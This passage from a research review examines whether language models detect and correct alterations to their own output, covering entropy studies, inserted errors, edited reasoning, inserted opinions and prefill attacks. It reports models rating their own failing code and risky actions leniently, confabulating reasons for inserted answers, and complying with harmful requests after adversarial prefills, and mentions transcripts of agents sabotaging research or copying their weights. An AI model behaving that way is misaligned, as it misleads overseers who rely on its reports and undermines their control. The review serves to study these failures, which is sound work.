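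The results may not apply to the strongest models. Cetoli chose models small enough for one graphics card and ran several in compressed form. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models asked only to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced assistant turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Cetoli's most serious omission for the question of self-monitoring is a condition in which the model reads altered text it did not write. Cetoli could have placed one model's corrupted answer in another model's context, or in the user's turn. Without this comparison, the rise in surprisal shows that models are sensitive to odd words, but not that this sensitivity depends on who wrote them.

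### Errors that look normal

A subtler alteration may barely affect the output probabilities. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems spread over several turns. They wrote the assistant's earlier answers themselves and, in the altered versions, made one wrong, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. They then checked whether the model's uncertainty in its next answer distinguished altered conversations from unaltered ones.

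They scored each measure by the chance that it would be higher for a randomly chosen altered conversation than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 means guessing. Peak entropy, the highest entropy at any token of the answer, scored exactly 0.500 in the ordinary chat models for which they reported it. The best measure of uncertainty scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. None of the four ordinary chat models expressed any doubt in 258 replies. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states scored above 0.98, so those states contained information about the wrong number that hardly showed in the output. This isn't evidence of self-monitoring, because the classifier could have succeeded by detecting that the number was wrong, regardless of who wrote it.

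Entropy can also rise in unaltered output. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that it jumped where a model's reasoning first went wrong and stayed higher in the faulty steps that followed. A model's stated confidence may not reflect this rise. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open-weight models state their confidence after each step of a maths problem. At the first error, their average stated confidence in the reasoning so far ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%, depending on the model. Even the model whose confidence fell most often showed a drop of ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors.

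Given these results, entropy is a poor test for tampering, because it can stay level after a plausible alteration and rise after an ordinary mistake.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey used unaltered text to compare a model's entropy on its own writing with its entropy on other models' writing. They collected answers from five chat models to the same 20 open questions, such as how vaccines work. They then ran each model over all five sets of answers and measured its entropy at every token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing were easier to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on the same set.

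G. and Lindsey tested Llama-3.1-70B with the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without any chat markers. The model's entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. They call this implicit recognition because it appears in the model's predictions without anyone asking who wrote the text.

The gap grew with model size. Among 11 chat models, it was roughly zero at 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. The smallest models in Cetoli's benchmark may therefore lack the effect.

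The difference in entropy also depended on training. G. and Lindsey measured it in OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The pretrained version had no lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text. The next version, trained to imitate example answers, had lower entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn but higher entropy on its own text in the other two formats. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text in every format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

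The effect appeared after two stages of training that don't require the model to learn from its own output, which complicates the idea that models learn to recognise their own text from the consequences of what they write. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that training only on the assistant's turns may make a model more confident in those turns, so its own text becomes less surprising, which makes it more confident still.

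The effect also varies in degree. G. and Lindsey had Llama write answers under one persona and read them under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was higher when the personas differed than when they matched, and lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default assistant. Since the same network wrote all the answers, entropy seems to depend on how well a text fits what the model would write in the current context, not just on which network produced it.

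### From surprisal to entropy

G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to surprisal. They took a context in which the model's entropy for the next token was *H*, added a token with surprisal *S*, and measured the new entropy, *H*′, at the following position. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the likeliest to much less likely ones, and found a roughly linear relation:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + β

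On the left, Δ*H* is the change in entropy, *H*′ − *H*, so Δ*H*/*H* is the change as a fraction of the original entropy. Since *H* is also the expected surprisal, (*S* − *H*)/*H* is the token's excess surprisal as a fraction of the expected surprisal. It is zero for a token as surprising as expected and negative for a less surprising one. The coefficient *a* measures how sensitive entropy is to this excess, and the constant β is the fractional change in entropy after a token with no excess.

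G. and Lindsey fitted the relation for a chat model in conversation, the same model reading web text, and its pretrained version reading web text. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three cases. But β was strongly negative in conversation and close to zero for web text, so entropy falls in conversation even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the entropy was 0.38 nats. For illustration, suppose that *a* is 0.2 and that β is −0.3 in a chat and 0 for web text.

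| Added token | Surprisal | Relative excess | New entropy in a chat | New entropy for web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.11 | −0.71 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| A token as surprising as expected | 0.38 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Sydney | 2.53 | +5.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For "Sydney" in a chat, the excess is (2.53 − 0.38)/0.38 = 5.66. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 1.13, and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.83. Entropy therefore rises by 83%, from 0.38 to 0.70 nats.

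The relation suggests how surprisal could make a model's entropy differ between its own text and foreign text. When a model writes at temperature 1, the first term averages about zero, because surprisal and entropy track each other closely over the length of a text, as *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) confirms. For foreign text the first term is often positive, which raises entropy. G. and Lindsey found that sampling temperature has a similar effect, even in a pretrained Llama model. Its entropy stayed roughly level when it wrote at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a higher one.

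But the relation has no term for who chose the token, so the rise after "Sydney" is the same whether the sampler drew that word or an experimenter inserted it.

An unexpected word also makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict, so a rise in entropy might reflect only the difficulty of the text. G. and Lindsey tested this by steering, or changing a model's internal states while leaving the text the same. They grouped tokens by surprisal, averaged the internal states in each group, and pushed the model's states towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprisal lowered it. A similar test with the model's internal representation of its own entropy had almost no effect, changing the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats. So an internal estimate of surprisal helps determine how uncertain the model is, at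 least in Llama-3.1-70B.

How the estimate does this is still unclear. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which affect the spread of the output probabilities more than other neurons do. These neurons could be the last step in the process, but G. and Lindsey didn't test for a connection.

They also compared Llama's internal states in conversations containing its own answers with those in conversations containing answers from a much smaller Qwen model. Although the chat format was the same, the directions in which Llama represented surprisal and entropy in one case were nearly unrelated to those in the other. This could mean that Llama processes its own text differently, beyond any difference in surprisal. But the Qwen answers probably also differed in style and quality, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

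### Openings that contradict the plan

An experimenter can reduce differences in style by using the model's own words in a conversation where it would be unlikely to say them. G. and Lindsey took their "Haggis is" opening from the chat model's answer to a request to describe haggis. They used it as a prefill in two conversations, one where the user had asked about haggis and one where the user had asked the model to think of any food, when it would usually have chosen something else. They did the same for seven other topics, including sports, inventions and philosophers.

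In all eight, the chat model's entropy was higher when the opening contradicted its likely choice. The average covers the 6th to the 300th token, so the effect wasn't limited to the words just after the prefill. The pretrained model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a food narrowed its wide range of possible answers. G. and Lindsey conclude that the chat model had already settled on a topic and that the prefill conflicted with it.

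Of these experiments, this one most resembles the exchange of "grey" and "green" at Lund. "Haggis is" is an ordinary way to begin an answer about a food, and a reader who didn't know the model's habits would have no reason to object to it. But "haggis" is an improbable token after the open request, so its surprisal might explain the rise without any stored plan. The two requests also differ, since one already names the topic.

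Two more prefills would help distinguish between these explanations. One would name the food the model usually chooses, to test whether entropy stays low when the prefill fits the plan. The other would begin with an unusual word but still lead to the planned food. If entropy rose just as much after that opening, surprisal would be enough to explain the result. G. and Lindsey's separate cache-patching tests suggest that the model's explicit answers about prefills depend on a different mechanism than the rise in entropy does.

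### Why higher entropy isn't compensation

Speakers can correct a shift in their voice that they don't report hearing. Similarly, a language model's probabilities can change after a swap that its reply never mentions. The similarity is limited because the researchers asked the speakers what they had heard, but Cetoli didn't ask the models about the swaps. A model that doesn't mention a swap may just be answering the user's question.

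Entropy doesn't show whether a model is compensating for an altered word, because it doesn't measure which continuations the model favours. Suppose an experimenter changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the output of two models. The first then gives a 50% probability to ending the sentence and 50% to adding "sorry, Canberra". The second gives 50% to ending the sentence and 50% to describing Sydney's harbour. If each continuation is treated as a single option, the entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but only the first model is likely to correct the change.

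Higher entropy also does not return the answer to its original course. In G. and Lindsey's relation, when β is close to zero, entropy that has risen stays high as long as later tokens are about as surprising as expected. In a chat, entropy tends to fall again, but the same tendency is present when nobody has altered the text.

A rise in a model's entropy after an altered word is more like the slowing of Logan and Crump's typists, since neither reaction corrects the error. But the typists slowed only after their own errors, whereas a model's entropy should rise after any improbable token, whoever chose it.

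Some of Cetoli's replies show a model moving back towards its original answer. When Gemma 4 31B was giving the capital of Australia, the program changed the first word of its answer to "canoe". The model wrote "Canoeberra", then interrupted itself and answered "Canberra". To measure compensation, an experimenter would have to count how often the model returns to its original answer and how often it follows the altered word instead.

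## Whether models correct errors placed in their own answers

Corrections are easiest to count when a question has a right answer. An experimenter puts an error into the model's answer, lets the model continue and checks whether it still reaches the right result. Such a recovery is the closest thing in a language model to a speaker's compensation, because the model returns to the result it would have reached without the alteration. An inserted opinion has no right answer to return to, so experimenters can only measure whether the model resists it.

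Correction is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than compensation. A speaker who lowers her voice after an upward shift is restoring a pitch that nobody else would consider correct, whereas a model that corrects "1 + 1 = 3" may be doing what any reader would do. Researchers therefore compare how models treat the same error in their own words and in someone else's.

### The same error in two places

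In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) made this comparison with 14 open-weight models. None was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the internal condition, Tsui placed the error in the model's answer as a prefill and let the model continue. In the external condition, Tsui put the same question and error in the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn.

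The errors came from three datasets. One has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. Another has 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted an error. The third has 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui counted how often each model reached the right final answer and calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

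blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors ÷ accuracy after external errors)

A blind spot of 0 means a model recovers equally often in both conditions, and 1 means it never recovers from internal errors. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 1.9% of internal errors and 65.2% of external ones. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. The table shows some of Tsui's results for other models and tasks.

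| Model | Task | Right after internal error | Right after external error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 1.9% | 65.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Tracking shuffled objects | 9.6% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial questions | 42.7% | 99.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School maths | 65.5% | 97.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | School maths | 91.6% | 88.9% | −3.1% |

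Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) almost always answered the trivial questions correctly when the error was the user's, so ignorance can't explain why it left more than half of the errors in its own answers uncorrected. But the conditions also differ in whether the model has to write more. After "The answer is 3", the assistant's turn is complete and the model can end it. A user's message calls for a reply, in which the model can work out the answer afresh without noticing the mistake.

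### "Wait" and the training data

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the internal error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school problems, average accuracy after internal errors rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for external errors. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised accuracy to about 60%. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but rarely started to without an added word. This doesn't show that they had already detected the errors, because "Wait" hints that something is wrong.

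Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use in post-training. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in public datasets. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of text written by reasoning models. A model trained on almost no examples of an assistant interrupting itself will give such an interruption a low probability, whether or not it has detected the error.

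To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included self-correction. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, although more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. On the school problems, accuracy after internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy after external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot because it is calculated from the ratio of the two accuracies. Without that fall, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%, so most of the improvement came from correcting more internal errors.

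The reasoning models that Tsui tested had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B can run with reasoning on or off. When an error was placed in its own answer, its average accuracy was 84.3% with reasoning and 11.7% without. Both modes use the same network, so a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the gap. These models all date from 2025. Newer commercial models are harder to test because most providers don't let outsiders write the beginning of an answer.

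### Role, position and authorship

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded these states at the last token of each error, and he calls the average difference between the internal and external versions the conversational-role direction. Steering Llama's states along this direction, towards the external version, raised accuracy after internal errors on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Steering equally strongly in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The conversational-role direction also worked on the other datasets, but Llama's accuracy on the school problems stayed below half its level after external errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the states along this direction, so it must work mostly in another way.

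Tsui limits his claim to conversational role. External and internal errors differ in both role label and position in the conversation, and his design can't vary the two separately. It also can't test whether authorship matters, because someone other than the model wrote the error in both conditions.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, partly separated the effect of a claim's role from that of its position. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning, repeated it word for word later in the conversation and asked the model to check its reasoning. They measured how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised this rate by only 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. They estimated the effect of role at 46.7 points when the repeated claim was in a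 "memory" block of the system message instead. So position alone seems to explain little.

Almost half of the memory block's effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The model rejected the error in 16.7% of cases without a repeated claim, 40.0% when the claim was repeated between plain tags that assigned no role, and 70.0% when it was repeated in the memory block. Each condition had only 30 problems, and Chen and colleagues had picked ones where the model failed to correct the error unprompted, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

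Moving an error into the user's message doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (March 2025) pasted a reasoning model's earlier working into the user's message under the words "Below is your previous thought", changing as little as one digit of the result. In one case the right product was 159,973,388,714,262, and they changed 388 to 389. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and reached a final addition that gives the right product, but wrote down the altered one. On a handful of word problems, R1 and two other Chinese models always adopted the changed digit, while OpenAI's o3-mini never did. The phrase "your previous thought" may have made the models more likely to accept the error, but Cui and colleagues didn't test a version that attributed the working to someone else.

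### Errors the model made itself

Inserted errors may differ from the errors a model makes on its own. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Tsui regards this as a lower bound on the share of errors they could have caught. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The 64.5% blind spot therefore does not estimate how often models overlook real errors that they could correct.

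Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they tried to teach self-correction in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked examples contained wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on error-free examples and collected the errors it made.

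The models that had learned from inserted errors recognised new errors of that kind, but usually missed the natural errors made by the second copies. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. The program that inserted the multiplication errors could reproduce more than 95% of the natural ones exactly, so the cause wasn't a narrow choice of errors. Wu and colleagues suspect that natural errors depend on their context in a way that random insertions don't. Tsui's further training may have the same weakness, since he tested it only on errors from other sources.

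Theron studied errors that models had made themselves. The models' stated confidence barely fell after these errors. At the first error, he replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10% and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps, to see how stated doubt affects a model that has nothing to correct. The table shows how often the model finished with the right answer.

| Model | After an error, "95%" | After an error, "10%" | After a sound step, "95%" | After a sound step, "10%" |
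|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The inserted doubt led all four models to correct more errors, but it also led them to abandon sound reasoning. If it had only released corrections that the models were holding back, it should have done little harm after sound steps. The models seem instead to have treated the number as evidence about their own reasoning, somewhat as the speakers at Lund treated an inserted word as evidence of what they had said. Theron didn't test whether the models would react the same way to a stranger's "10%", and they might have.

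### Correcting without saying so

When a model gave the same answer after a reasoning step was altered, Lanham and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had ignored the step or corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. A language model then judged whether the continuation silently bypassed the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

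| Questions | Accuracy without alteration | Bypassed | Corrected openly | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because two people who checked 500 continuations always agreed on whether the model had followed the error. How often the model was judged to have bypassed the error rather than openly corrected it depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Gemma did far better on school maths than Llama did in Tsui's test, where Llama's figure was 1.9%, but differences in the materials probably explain much of the gap. Tsui's errors had already led to a wrong answer, whereas Gemma still had to work out the rest of the problem and could return to the numbers in the question.

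Some reasoning models give the right final answer even when they leave an error uncorrected in their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the beginning of a model's reasoning. In one example the reasoning ended at $20, but the model then gave the right answer, $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered in this way on 55% to 78% of school problems and corrected the error in their reasoning on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning more often, on 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

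These models resemble speakers who correct a shift in pitch but report hearing no shift. But the models might be solving the problem again when they write the answer. Phan and colleagues still saw the pattern after hiding the question, so solving it again can't fully explain the result. Without inserted errors, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases, which again suggests that natural errors are harder to recover from than inserted ones.

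A model's internal states may also contain information about errors that the model never corrects. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier used the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B to tell wrong reasoning from right, with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 means guessing. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. But the classifier already scored 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, so it may have partly detected that the model was likely to fail, and not only that it had made a mistake. Yuan and colleagues also tried to use this information to improve the model's answers and gained almost nothing, so the model may not be able to use information just because its internal states contain it.

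### Milder judgments of its own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closer to testing authorship, although they asked models to judge finished work instead of correcting it. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks such as rating code for correctness. The model itself or another model had written the code, which appeared either in a user's message or in the assistant's previous turn.

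GPT-5 rated its own code fixes, and software tests showed which ones worked. When the fixes appeared in a user's message, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with a score of 0.99. When they appeared in its own previous turn, the score fell to 0.92, mainly because GPT-5 rated failing code more generously. Claude Sonnet 4's score on the same fixes stayed at 0.99 when they appeared in its own previous turn. Across pairs of models, the leniency was strongest when a model judged code it had actually written.

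So neither the assistant's role nor the quality of the code can account for the whole effect. Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. But in a set of computer tasks, models also gave milder ratings to risky actions that only appeared to be their own.

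The bias could arise even if the models don't represent who wrote the code. G. and Lindsey found that a model's own text lowers its entropy most in the assistant's turn, and a model might rate code more highly there because it finds the code more predictable. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the bias made their models worse at finding faults in their own work.

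### How far a failure to correct shows a failure to monitor

A model's failure to correct an inserted error is weak evidence that it did not detect the error. The model may have detected it but given a correction a low probability, as Tsui's account of the training data suggests. Goel and colleagues trained a classifier that could detect wrong numbers from the internal states of models that never expressed doubt. Natural errors are better evidence of a failure of monitoring, because the models in Tsui's check rarely recovered from them even when a user presented them. However, those models may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

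A direct test of self-monitoring would place a model's own errors and another model's errors in the assistant's turn, match them for surprisal and difficulty, and compare how often the model corrects each kind. Of these experiments, only the one by Khullar and colleagues varied who wrote the text while keeping the role the same, and it measured ratings rather than corrections.

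## Whether models can say that their output was altered

A model may detect an alteration without correcting it, so several research groups have asked models directly whether someone changed their output. A model's answers, like a human speaker's, depend partly on how readily it says "yes", so researchers also have to ask about unaltered output.

### Edited reasoning

In November 2025, Cywiński and colleagues edited the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on maths problems for an informal study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

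Napa and colleagues then ran a larger test on four open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They collected each model's reasoning on difficult exam questions and competition maths problems, then edited a random half of these texts. Some edits were small, such as inserting an irrelevant sentence or deleting or paraphrasing one step. The drastic edits deleted the second half of the reasoning, paraphrased a long stretch of it, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

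Without a warning, the models didn't comment on the edits and detected them no better than chance. In the main tests, the instructions therefore said that someone might or might not have changed the reasoning. Accuracy was still usually only a little above 50%, and often too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, most scores on the exam questions were consistent with guessing. The tests could have missed a weak ability, though, because a model that guessed would usually score between 43% and 57% on 200 questions, and between 32% and 68% on the 30 competition problems.

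In one version, the models judged their reasoning after it was complete. In another, they received the first half, continued it and had to flag any changes as they went. The second version is closer to altered feedback because the models were still writing, but in most cases they did no better. Even the unaltered reasoning may not have fitted its context perfectly, because the models had apparently written it before the experimenters added the instruction about tampering to the prompt.

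Napa and colleagues also tested whether models could find an edit when told that there was one and what kind it was. On general exam questions, the models located an inserted sentence between 42.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 89.5% (Qwen3) of the time. For deleted or paraphrased steps, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

The inserted sentence was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate, and it stood out in a problem about, say, a FORTRAN program. When the experimenters inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection accuracy fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 50%, so failing to notice the sentence can't fully explain this result. Some models may have failed to give their verdict in the required form, and the scoring program could have counted that as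 an error.

When the models succeeded, they often used evidence available to any careful reader. Kimi located one deleted step because the reasoning went through the answer options in order but skipped H. The models were also about as good at detecting edits to other models' reasoning as they were at detecting edits to their own.

### Inserted preferences

Wang and colleagues avoided obvious intrusions like the rainforest sentence by inserting opinions on trivial questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. A model might reject a harmful or political statement because of its training, even without detecting that someone else wrote it, but its training gives it less reason to reject a preference for blockbuster games.

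They started with 1,527 questions and asked each model every question in seven different wordings. They kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option all seven times, which left between 346 and 673 questions for each of eight models. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, breaking off in the middle of a sentence
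- at the beginning of its answer, for about 25 words
- in an earlier answer, after which the user asked for one final choice.

Some developers, including Claude's, don't let outsiders write in a model's hidden reasoning, so for these models the inserted reasoning appeared in the visible answer after a tag.

In the main tests, each model had written the inserted text itself after being told to argue for a given option. The same network had therefore produced the text, but in a different context, and the text often supported an option that the model would not have chosen.

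To measure detection, Wang and colleagues let the model continue and then asked it whether all of its previous output was its own or someone had inserted part of it. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the final answer had moved away from the inserted opinion.

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% of inserted openings and 9% of inserted earlier answers. It raised no false alarms on unaltered answers. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 55% for earlier answers and 68% for the other two kinds.

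Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported far more alterations, including 89% of insertions in its reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. Four other models, from the Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, almost never answered "not me". These rates aren't strictly comparable, because each model had its own set of questions.

### Detection and resistance

Reporting an insertion was only weakly related to resisting it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was 0.08. The table shows how often reporting and resistance occurred together in Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference. The "both" and "neither" columns follow from the published rates.

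| Place of the insertion | Both reported and resisted | Reported only | Resisted only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Opening of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier answer | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Opus usually followed an inserted opening, even when it later reported the insertion. To resist, it would have had to reverse itself partway through a sentence. When the inserted text was an earlier answer, Opus could state its usual preference in reply to the user's next message, and it often did so without reporting the insertion.

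The "resisted only" cases resemble the speakers who corrected a shift in their voice without reporting it, but a stable preference could also produce them, even if the model registered nothing unusual about the text. A person who likes tea can read a good argument for coffee and still choose tea. Two further results from Wang and colleagues support this explanation. Switching the inserted text from the option Opus preferred to the one it didn't multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. When they added back questions on which Opus had been less consistent, it resisted less often, while its detection rate hardly changed.

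When Opus explained why it had changed its mind, it sometimes treated the inserted answer as its own and made up a reason for it, as happened in some of Cetoli's trials. In one conversation, the inserted answer favoured an open-plan office. Opus then chose a private nook and said its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially".

The gap between resistance and detection was wider on more serious questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics or about traits such as power-seeking. Opus resisted text inserted in its reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. In its continuations, it objected to the question or, like Franken's "self-blamers", called the inserted answer its own mistake. It almost never denied writing the text.

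### The effect of the question

In their default question, Wang and colleagues explained to Opus that someone might have inserted text and called this a "prefill attack". Opus detected fewer alterations of every kind when they asked only whether it had written every word of its previous turns. When they let Opus reason before answering, its balanced accuracy for insertions in its reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in that comparison, and it detected about 95% of them. For inserted earlier answers, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to around 70%.

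Opus was clearly telling altered text from unaltered text, because a balanced accuracy of 96% is possible only if the false-alarm rate is 8% or less. These gains alone would not establish that, since Opus could also have improved its score just by saying "not me" more readily.

Its low score on the default question may have reflected caution. Balanced accuracy penalises a subject who reports an alteration only when very sure, like the cautious speaker in the earlier example of signal detection. Suppose that Opus had raised one false alarm in 650 unaltered answers instead of none. With a hit rate of 35%, its sensitivity would be

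d′ = z(35%) − z(0.15%) ≈ −0.39 + 2.96 ≈ 2.6

A subject with this sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would be right about 90% of the time. This assumes that the evidence for tampering varies in the same way for altered and unaltered text, which may be wrong. If a third of the insertions were obvious and the rest undetectable, Opus would have the same hit rate, but being less cautious would not make it more accurate. The large gain from letting it reason makes that split less likely, at least for insertions in its reasoning. Even so, formatting probably accounts for some of the 95%, because the inserted reasoning followed a tag that Opus rarely writes in casual answers.

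Wang and colleagues also tried warning Opus before it continued the text. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But Opus moved away from its own unaltered earlier answers 12% of the time, compared with 1% without the warning.

Suspicion had the opposite effect on Franken's self-blamers, who corrected their pitch less once they knew that the shifts were artificial. The tasks differ, because a speaker has no error of her own to correct if the equipment changed her pitch, while learning that someone inserted an opinion gives a model a reason to abandon it. The warning also told Opus to "refuse to be steered by content that wasn't yours", so the rise in resistance may show only that it followed instructions.

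### Replaced turns in a conversation

Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 198 conversations from public datasets. In each conversation, they replaced one assistant turn, usually with text from another model. They told the models which turn to examine and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that it came from a different source than the other assistant turns.

They used the area under the curve to measure how well the ratings separated replaced turns from original ones, as Goel and colleagues did. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, three other Claude models scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means that its ratings did distinguish the two kinds of turn, but it usually rated the original ones as more suspicious.

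This test doesn't measure self-monitoring, because Opus 4.6 wrote none of the conversation it judged. The original turns came from the datasets, and the model could succeed by noticing that one turn didn't match those around it.

Models that could tell that a turn was foreign often couldn't say which sentences were. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini had written all 13 sentences of the replaced turn. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% chance that the turn was foreign but marked only the last sentence. Opus 4.6 was best at judging whole turns but had one of the lowest scores for marking sentences. It may have looked for sentences that stood out from the rest of the turn, which works poorly when the entire turn has been replaced.

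When asked only to continue a conversation containing altered output, models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies, even when they could easily detect the alteration. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the experimenters replaced an assistant turn with an unrelated passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% chance that the passage had been inserted when asked about it, but did not mention it when asked only to continue the conversation. If a model doesn't mention an alteration, that is therefore weaker evidence that it failed to detect it, and this applies to most models in Cetoli's benchmark.

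High detection rates can also be misleading if we don't know how often a model disowns output it did produce. Wang and colleagues showed models 500 transcripts in which an AI agent sabotaged research, copied its own weights or did something similar, and presented the agent's actions as the model's own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" to 88% of them. They had no transcripts of Opus itself behaving this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would have disowned its own misconduct.

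### "Did you mean to say that?"

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked models whether they had intended their output instead of whether they had produced it. They gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered once freely and once after the researchers had written the opening of its answer for it, which often led it to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

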